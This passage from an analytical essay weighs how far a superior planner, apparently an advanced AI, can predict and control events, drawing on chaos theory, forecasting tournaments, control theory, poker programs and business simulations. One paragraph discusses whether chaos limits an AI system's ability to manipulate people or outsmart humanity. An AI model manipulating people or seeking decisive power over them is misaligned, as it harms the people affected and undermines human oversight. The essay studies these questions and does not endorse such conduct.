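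The labels are some evidence of which assumption is right. Their variance is about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, so the contents probably don't vary much. But if the contents had a standard deviation of 10, the labels would still be this close together about one time in ten. A more intelligent player can do this calculation correctly, but needs more boxes to be much surer of the answer.

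In practice, planners often don't know how large their errors are. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing which charitable projects to fund, argues that the Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. It also objects to expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities. A planner can treat such estimates more cautiously, but has to guess how much more cautious to be.

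Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether a superintelligence would escape the problem. One hoped it would recognise more easily than people do how unreliable its beliefs were. Another expected the problem to be about as serious, because the universe is more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't model itself fully, though a superintelligence would probably have better tools for dealing with this. An AI system could keep better records of its forecasts than most people do and learn from them how far to trust the next one. This works well for forecasting next week's sales, where thousands of earlier forecasts can be checked against actual sales, but much less well for a decision nobody has faced before.

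## How far ahead the weather, societies and people can be predicted

A planner can learn from good records how much to trust its forecasts, but records help only where forecasting is possible. Premise 3 is that strategy in human affairs has inputs at least as uncertain as a factory's, and premise 4 is that a superior planner cannot remove much of that uncertainty. The weather is the best-studied case of a limit on prediction, because meteorologists know the physics and check their forecasts every day. Researchers have also measured how well they can predict people's lives, online fashions and political events, but it is less clear how much better methods or data could reduce the remaining error.

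### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, an error of size δ at the start grows exponentially, to δe^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Solving for that time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Here T is how long the forecast stays useful, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. T is the prediction horizon if Δ is the error at which the forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average.

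If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. When the initial error is a thousandth of what is tolerable, the forecast lasts for ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 40 days, and each further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20.

Pinball is chaotic too. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. A player who measured the ball's position to a hundredth of a millimetre could predict about five bounces. Measuring it to the width of an atom, 100,000 times more precisely, would add only about seven bounces.

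Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits even a superintelligence, and they identify several sources of error. Instruments are imprecise, scientists have tested their theories only under certain conditions, computers round off their calculations, outside forces disturb the system, and quantum effects make some uncertainty unavoidable at the scale of atoms. They also argue that a task may leave little room for superhuman skill because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, as with predicting some chaotic systems.

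They accept, however, that a chaotic system's statistics are sometimes predictable. For example, a forecaster can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but can estimate how many wet days July usually has. This doesn't work for every system, because the statistics sometimes change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. Errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. In a standard model of turbulence, each time meteorologists halve the size of the smallest swirl they can measure, they extend the forecast by only 63% as much as the previous halving did. However good the instruments become, these extensions add up to no more than 2.7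 times the first one.

For decades, most meteorologists have put the limit for a single detailed forecast at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a finding that ensemble forecasts, which average many runs from slightly different starting states, have some skill for up to about 23 days. Heninger and Johnson's claim that forecasts become useless after about 10 days is too pessimistic for ensembles. Vonich and Hakim also cite an estimate that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend the skill of ordinary forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

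### AI weather models and the two-week limit

AI models have improved everyday weather forecasts. They learn from decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular use in February 2025 and reported that it outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures. If errors double every two days and the new forecast has 20% less error throughout, it stays useful for about 15 hours longer.

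Vonich and Hakim asked whether much longer forecasts might be possible. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to search for better starting states in hindsight:

1. Start from the official reconstruction of the weather at a given time in 2020 and run GraphCast forward two days.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather actually did, and calculate how small changes to the starting state would reduce the error.
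3. Make those changes and run the forecast again, up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and repeat.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and always by at least 77%. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the errors meteorologists typically make in estimating it. For 61 of the starting times, they optimised the forecasts over 32 days instead of 14. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard for large-scale pressure patterns, and were still detectably better than ordinary forecasts at 33 days.

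These forecasts are a benchmark that nobody could have achieved at the time, because the method needs to know the weather of the following weeks. The method also doesn't provide a standard correction that forecasters could apply from now on. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all their corrections to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%.

The corrections may also have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast itself. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, at four days, while GraphCast's fell by 62%. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the corrected data, which may explain part of the difference.

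In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim examined this problem in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, again in hindsight. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better forecast isn't enough to tell whether the starting state or the model was at fault. They then adjusted both at once, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so the new starting states are probably closer to the real weather.

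Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation for their first result is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days, and that small disturbances affect it less than Lorenz thought. If they are right, forecasts could be much better than today's, and premise 4 understates what a superior forecaster could do. But nobody has shown how such a forecaster could find the right starting state without seeing the future. GraphCast's errors also still grow exponentially. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from two almost identical starting states, the difference doubled about once a day from the third day on.

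### School grades, evictions and popular songs

People are partly predictable far in advance. For example, most will sleep tonight and go to work on Monday. Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies, and rejects the claim that nothing about a person can be predicted in the long run. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI system to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that such limits would not stop an AI system from outsmarting humanity, and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy also objects to this use of chaos theory.

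Researchers can measure how well they predict people without settling how chaotic a brain is. The largest such test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000, and had recorded almost 13,000 variables through repeated interviews by the time the child was nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", or perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

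The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and tested their predictions on others. They measured accuracy by the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

Perfect predictions would have an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone would have an R² of 0. Of 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, the best achieved about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11% smaller than predicting the average would, and an R² of 0.05 less than 3% smaller. A simple regression using just four variables did almost as well as the best teams.

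This is strong evidence that a more sophisticated calculation adds little when everyone has the same survey answers. It is much weaker evidence about a planner with different data. The teams knew nothing about what happened to the families while the children were between 9 and 15, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact.

Part of the teams' error was noise, meaning the variation in outcomes among families with identical answers to every question. No method can remove it without answers to more questions. The rest was bias and variance, which data on more families or a better method can reduce. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues used this division to interpret interviews with 40 of the families. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

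In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often people would share links on Twitter. They used hundreds of millions of posts and detailed information about the content and the users, including the users' past success. Their best model explained just under half of the variance, and the users' past success accounted for most of that.

Martin and colleagues then simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. Better predictions were possible in theory, but only if the forecaster knew almost exactly how appealing each post was. A small error in estimating that appeal considerably reduced the explained variance. They concluded that the realistic limit on prediction was probably not far above what they had achieved on Twitter.

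An earlier experiment came closer to rerunning history. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited about 14,000 people to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

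Someone who knew only how good the songs were could not have predicted the hits in a particular world, however well they calculated. This doesn't prove that prediction is limited in principle, because each world had different visitors. A planner who knew every visitor's tastes and the order they would arrive in might have predicted much more, though in practice no record company could know this.

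Forecasts of popularity improve quickly once there are early results to observe. In 2014 Justin Cheng and colleagues studied Facebook photos that had already been shared at least five times, and predicted whether the number of shares would double. Their program was right about 80% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The most useful clue was the speed of the first few shares. A planner who can wait for the first results before acting therefore needs much less foresight than one who has to commit at the start.

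Premise 3 looks right for individual lives and popular hits. A stock planner whose forecasts are off by 10% or even 30% has far better information than anyone trying to predict which family will be evicted or which song will be a hit. Other inputs to strategy are easier to predict, such as how many 30-year-olds a country will have in ten years, or the date of its next scheduled election. So the premise can't be true of every decision in business, politics or war.

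### Superforecasters and the case against superhuman forecasting

Political forecasting is closer to what a strategist needs. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a four-year tournament in which teams estimated the chances of events such as elections, wars and treaties. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and called roughly the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

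Tetlock reported that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. If political errors grew as in the formula for chaos, tripling the horizon would require cubing the ratio Δ/δ. Raising it from 10 to 1,000, for example, would take data a hundred times more precise. Superforecasters did not have such data, since they mostly read the same news as everyone else. So the other volunteers must have been limited largely by their judgement, which counts against premise 4.

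Forecasters are still less accurate the further ahead they predict, and how fast their accuracy falls depends on the subject. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. A later study by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

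In a 2025 essay that describes AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that AI can far surpass people only where human limitations matter a great deal, as in chess. They thought that most of the remaining error in forecasting is due to chance and that good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as possible.

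The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for events whose outcomes are not yet known. It uses the Brier score, the average of (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that AI systems were clearly behind superforecasters, who scored 0.081, while the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Language models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year.

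The gap between AI models and human superforecasters kept shrinking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put it at 0.017, about as much as AI models had gained in the previous year. If that trend continued, the models would catch up in November 2026, give or take a year.

### The 2026 results

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up already. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with a program that divides each question into smaller ones and searches for recent news. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', as was that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

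ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and suit a computer that can look up thousands of past values. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern unusual events that require judgement. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) still showed superforecasters well ahead around April, with a Brier score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

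Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024. The comparison therefore relies on statistical adjustments for differences in question difficulty. The institute agrees that these adjustments become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

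Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had been given. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than not making the market's forecast worse.

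Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids both problems in its own tournaments. People and AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus used 99 questions to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on these 99. For most types of question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

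On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the professionals gave to it. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on 1 December:

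| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---:|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Winter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals and the bots were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would occur by chance about 94% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they are equal. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gave a similar verdict for the spring, with an uncertainty range from a moderate advantage for the professionals (−4.87) to a smaller one for the bots (2.37). The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

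The best individual forecasters are still people, but their lead has shrunk. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and by the summer only four did. Combining more bots didn't help. The summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, probably because the weaker bots made the median less accurate.

Less formal competitions show the same convergence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, and a system from the company Preseen came third. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still compares the cups to exhibition matches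 because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed. People often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters can still improve, since they fail to read some web pages and are sometimes overconfident.

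Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do *meaningfully better* than trained people, and these results don't refute that. In the most careful comparison, AI does about as well. The Metaculus questions cover business, science and sport as well as geopolitics, so they test the prediction only indirectly. But the bots went from far behind to nearly level in about a year, and if they keep improving at anything like that rate, the prediction will soon be wrong. If good forecasters really are close to the limit of what can be predicted, the scores should instead level off near zero. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show which is happening.

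### Beating people without being certain

Even a forecaster who was much better than any person could be wrong often. If the evidence supports a probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Better judgement can eliminate a forecaster's error in reading the evidence, but only better evidence can reduce the uncertainty that remains. In an election where the public evidence gives the favourite a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, compared with 0.21 for one who says 70%. Perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01, because the favourite still has a 30% chance of losing.

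If a private poll is equally likely to raise the favourite's chance to 90% or lower it to 50%, the expected score after seeing it is (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. In this example, the poll improves the expected score four times as much as the better judgement does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's limit therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI system that reads every local newspaper, or has access to private messages, has a different limit from a person who reads the headlines. Premise 4 has the same weakness, because it treats as fixed some uncertainty that a planner could remove by collecting more evidence. The tournaments can't measure how much of the error more evidence would remove, because they measure only how well people and existing AI systems forecast, not how well anyone could.

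The superforecasters' score of 0.081 on ForecastBench roughly shows how far the best forecasts are from certainty. A forecaster with perfect judgement would get that score if the evidence on every question supported a probability of about 91% for the likelier outcome, and would be wrong about one time in eleven. A plan that needed seven such independent forecasts to be right would fail about half the time.

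A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it took a certain action, but the tournaments rarely test these. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how far this extends to conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

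A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a planner. Suppose a recession makes the opposition more likely to win an election, and the recession then continues. A forecast that the economy will probably be weak if the opposition wins would be correct, but voting for the government wouldn't prevent the weak economy. Researchers can seldom check forecasts about cause and effect, because they can't rerun history. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation, in which it can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

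AI systems and people can also share the same blind spots. Alexander notes that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Past events usually help forecasters because most things change slowly, but they helped much less here. A planner trying something unprecedented would have the same difficulty predicting how people would respond.

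## How a better planner can gain without seeing far ahead

A planner that can't forecast a distant event may not need to. It can respond to events as they happen, measure more often, make its surroundings easier to predict, or enter so many contests that luck averages out. Premise 4 is that a superior planner cannot remove much of the uncertainty in human affairs, and premise 5 is that small advantages do not add up to decisive ones. Whether these premises hold depends on how well those methods work.

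### Responding to events

A workshop closes in ten hours and has three jobs to do, each worth £100 if finished by then. Job A is equally likely to take two hours or six. Job B takes eight hours. Job C is equally likely to take four hours or nine. The workshop can find out how long A or C will take only by doing it, and can't abandon a job once it has started.

No fixed order earns more than £150 on average. For example, if the workshop does A and then B, it always finishes A but finishes B only half the time. The workshop does better with a policy of starting with A, then doing B if A took two hours and C if A took six. It then earns £200 three quarters of the time and £100 otherwise. That averages £175, the same as if it knew every duration in advance.

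This is an example of the stochastic knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag with items whose sizes are unknown until they go in. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) used these numbers to illustrate the "adaptivity gap". The gap is the largest ratio, across all versions of a problem, between the best policy's average result and the best fixed order's. The paper showed that the gap for the knapsack problem is between 1.25 and 4. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) raised the lower figure to 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37.

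Feedback can be worth more when mistakes are expensive. Suppose all three jobs are for one customer, who pays nothing if the workshop starts a job and doesn't finish it by closing time. The best fixed plan, such as doing A and stopping, then earns £100. A workshop that checks the clock after A can safely do B if A took two hours and stop if it took six, which earns £150 on average. Barak and Talgam-Cohen proved that in this all-or-nothing version a single check can raise the average by up to 69%, and that the full adaptivity gap is between 2 and 8.47.

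However, feedback doesn't help if it comes too late. Dean and colleagues describe a case that amounts to a hundred jobs, each equally likely to take no time at all or longer than the whole day. The workshop would finish about 50 if it knew in advance which jobs were long, but without that knowledge even the best policy finishes only one on average, because the first long job uses up the day and nothing gives warning of it.

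Feedback is worth far more in some other problems than in the knapsack problem. Someone who guesses a secret number between 1 and 1,000 in an order fixed in advance needs about 500 guesses on average. If each wrong guess gets the answer "higher" or "lower", ten guesses are always enough, because each one can halve the remaining range. Even a more intelligent guesser can't guarantee success in nine, because nine guesses are enough for at most 511 numbers.

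### How much control an observation can provide

The same kind of limit applies to controlling things. Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits, and a state known for certain has an entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

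ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I.

Here ΔH is how much a controller reduces the system's entropy, and I is the information, in bits, that its observations give about the system's state. Each bit observed therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

For example, a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and its owner wants it off. If the only control is a button that reverses the lamp's state, pressing it without looking still leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off. Looking through the door provides one bit of information, which is exactly enough to decide whether to press the button. If the lamp has a separate "off" button, the owner doesn't need to look, because that button leaves the lamp off either way.

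Touchette and Lloyd also applied the bound to a chaotic system, the equation

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

With r = 4, small errors double on average at each step, so an error of 0.01 makes a forecast useless after about seven steps. But a controller can hold x near 0.75, where it would stay if nothing disturbed it, with small changes to r. If x drifts to 0.74, the next value would be about 0.77, but lowering r by 2.5% for one step brings x back to 0.75. The controller has to measure x at every step, but the measurement error only has to be about half the error allowed in x.

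Chaos limits planners much less if they can keep observing and intervening. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so predicting 12 bounces takes a starting measurement about 240 million times finer than the error the player can tolerate. A machine that could nudge the ball accurately after every bounce would need measurements only five times finer than that error. Both approaches take about 28 bits of information over 12 bounces, but the machine would collect about 2.3 bits per bounce instead of needing them all at the start.

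A poor controller may get much less out of its observations than the bound allows. A better planner can come closer to the bound but can't exceed it without better sensors or more powerful actions. Entropy is also only part of what matters, since a perfectly predictable factory can still lose money. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extended this approach to chaotic systems with many variables and used it to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

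### Actions with unpredictable effects

Even a controller that sees everything can fail if it doesn't know what its actions will do. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed this with a very simple system. Let x be how far something is from where the planner wants it, and u the planner's correction. In the next period,

x(next) = a·x + b·u,

where a is how much the problem grows if left alone and b is how strongly the correction works. Both vary at random from period to period. The planner knows the odds and sees x exactly, but has to choose u before learning a and b. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, note that economists use models like this because they can't predict how strongly the economy will respond to a policy.

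The best correction is proportional to x, so u = hx for some number h. The average of x² is then multiplied in each period by the average of (a + hb)², and the smallest value this can take is

m = var(a) + ā² − [cov(a, b) + āb̄]² / [var(b) + b̄²],

where ā and b̄ are the averages of a and b. If m is below 1, the planner can keep the problem under control. If m is above 1, the average of x² grows without limit whatever the planner does.

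Suppose a is fixed and b averages 1. The largest standard deviation of b that the planner can tolerate is then 1/√(a² − 1):

| Growth per period if left alone | Largest tolerable variation in the correction's effect |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 218% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 58% |
| 200% | 35% |

A planner can control a slowly growing problem with very unreliable tools, but a fast-growing one requires reliable tools. Even when the tools are reliable enough to control the problem, good planning still matters. If the problem doubles each period and the effect of a correction varies by 50%, the best correction is 80% of the one that would be best if b were always 1. On average, the full correction would leave x² the same size, while the smaller one shrinks it by 20% per period.

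More intelligence does not change the threshold as long as a and b are unpredictable. A planner that learned b just before acting could eliminate the problem whenever b wasn't zero, so the limit comes from missing information. Ding, Peres and colleagues later proved a related impossibility result for controllers whose observations contain random errors proportional to the quantity being measured.

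The threshold can also overstate how hard a system is to control. Ranade and Sahai (2017) point out in *Control Capacity* that it concerns the average of x², and they work out limits for weaker and stronger kinds of stability. Suppose a fire doubles in size every hour, and each hour a crew has a 70% chance of putting it out. The formula gives m = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the fire counts as uncontrollable, yet the chance that it is still burning after ten hours is about 1 in 170,000. The average of the squared size grows because a fire that survived that long would be more than a thousand times as large. Whether the crew's performance counts as control depends on how bad such a rare fire would be.

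Ku and colleagues found that a planner who cares less about the future may deliberately let the system become unstable. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, an optimal rule exists whenever m is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But if m is between 1 and 1.11, the system is unstable even when the planner follows that rule.

### Making the surroundings predictable

Pressing the lamp's "off" button removes uncertainty without any observation. Planners can often arrange something similar, such as by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Ranade and Sahai similarly describe control as reducing uncertainty by "moving the world to a known point".

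Preventing a bad year can be worth more than preparing for it with a perfect forecast. For the farmer with three crops, a perfect forecast was worth $7,016 a year. If he could irrigate and drain his fields so that every year gave normal yields, he would earn $118,600 a year, which is $10,210 more than his best plan earns on average.

People also use this method with one another. A publisher can take orders before printing instead of forecasting demand, and a factory can sign a fixed-price contract for steel instead of forecasting its price. So premise 4 is too strong if it means that planners can reduce uncertainty only by forecasting better.

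But changing the surroundings takes money, authority or physical access, which a planner may not have at first. The idea is also often simple enough for rivals to copy. A better planner gains mainly by noticing which changes are easy to make and would remove the most uncertainty. When the uncertainty comes from other people's choices, those people may refuse or break a contract, and trying to restrict their options may provoke resistance.

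### Repeated contests

Like the gambler with a 51% chance of winning each bet, a planner with a 52% chance of winning each contest gains little from one but a lot from many, as long as the contests are independent:

| Contests | Chance of winning a majority |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% |

In 1,001 contests, the planner wins 520.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 15.8. It needs 501 wins for a majority, which is more than one standard deviation below its average. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. An edge half as large therefore needs about four times as many contests to be equally reliable.

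*Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this effect to argue that small advantages can have large consequences. The chess program Komodo has an expected score of 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

This calculation ignores draws, which count as half a win. A score of 94% could mean that Komodo wins 88% of the games and draws the other 12%. It would then fail to win the match only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. So ignoring draws doesn't exaggerate Komodo's advantage here. Assuming that the games are independent might exaggerate it, because if Carlsen found a position that Komodo played badly, he could try to reach it again in the next game.

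Shared luck like this weakens the effect of repetition. Suppose a political party fights 1,001 local contests using the same theory about what voters want. Its average chance in each contest is 52%, but it is higher everywhere if the theory is right and lower everywhere if it is wrong, with equal odds:

| Chance per contest if the theory is right or wrong | Chance of winning a majority of 1,001 |
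|---|---:|
| 52% either way | 90% |
| 54% or 50% | 75% |
| 57% or 47% | 51% |

In the last row, the correlation between the results of any two contests is only about 0.01, which someone looking at a few contests would hardly notice. Yet it removes almost all the benefit of repetition. When the party's chance of winning each contest is either 57% or 47%, more contests would only bring its overall chance closer to 50%. A better planner might notice early that the theory was failing and change it, so feedback again matters more than the original forecast.

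Advantages can also grow because a planner reinvests what it has won. An investor who earns 6% a year has 61% more after 50 years than one who started with the same amount and earned 5%. That is a large gain from one percentage point, but it takes half a century and wouldn't let one investor overpower all the others. Premise 5 is false as a general rule, but repetition makes an advantage decisive only when there are enough contests, luck in one is mostly independent of luck in the others, and the planner can survive losing some of them.

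### Chains of steps and second chances

If a plan needs all ten of its steps to succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance, the plan succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A better planner who raised each step's chance to 95% would succeed 60% of the time.

Now suppose the first planner gets no better at any step but can retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which lowers its failure rate from 10% to 1%, and the ten-step plan succeeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time.

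| | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---:|
| 90% per step, one attempt | 35% |
| 95% per step, one attempt | 60% |
| 90% per step, one retry | 90% |
| 95% per step, one retry | 98% |

In this example, recovering from failure matters much more than planning better. But the retries have to be independent. If half of all failures have a cause that would also make the second attempt fail, such as a wrong assumption or an alerted opponent, the planner with a 90% chance of success per step completes the whole plan only 57% of the time. The planner also has to notice the failure and survive it.

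Skill and recovery are hard to separate in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a long sequence of actions, each with a small chance of a blunder. A chess player who blunders on 1% of moves gets through 40 moves without a blunder 67% of the time, compared with 45% for one who blunders on 2%. That is a large advantage if a single blunder loses the game, but a smaller one if both players can usually recover.

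### Poker programs

Poker was an early test of whether a better planner could beat people despite hidden information and a lot of luck. In 2015, the program Claudico finished behind four professionals after 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with no cap on bet size. In January 2017, its successor Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals, two of whom had also played Claudico. Libratus won an average of about 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

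That average is tiny compared with the luck in a single hand. If the result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 15 big blinds, a player with this edge has about a 62% chance of being ahead after 1,000 hands, 84% after 10,000 and more than 99.9% after 120,000. Libratus calculated a strategy that was hard to exploit whatever cards its opponents held, and each night it repaired weaknesses that the professionals had found during the day. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus also beat professionals at six-player tables.

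These programs had the rules and the odds of every card, and they could play thousands of hands without going bankrupt. A business or a government rarely has any of these advantages.

### Simulated and real businesses

Running a simulated business is somewhat closer to ordinary planning. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could manage a vending machine over a long period by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the model might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. Each task was easy by itself, so the results depended heavily on avoiding and correcting mistakes.

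Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, later made the simulation less predictable in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Suppliers may try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

Better models have earned much more despite this noise. On the leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, more than twice the $7,343 of the tenth-ranked model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The record had risen by about $822 a month. Astra's lead over the second-ranked model, Claude Opus 5, is less certain. Opus 5 averaged $11,182, and if the leaderboard's margins are standard errors, two equally good models would differ by at least that gap about 7% of the time.

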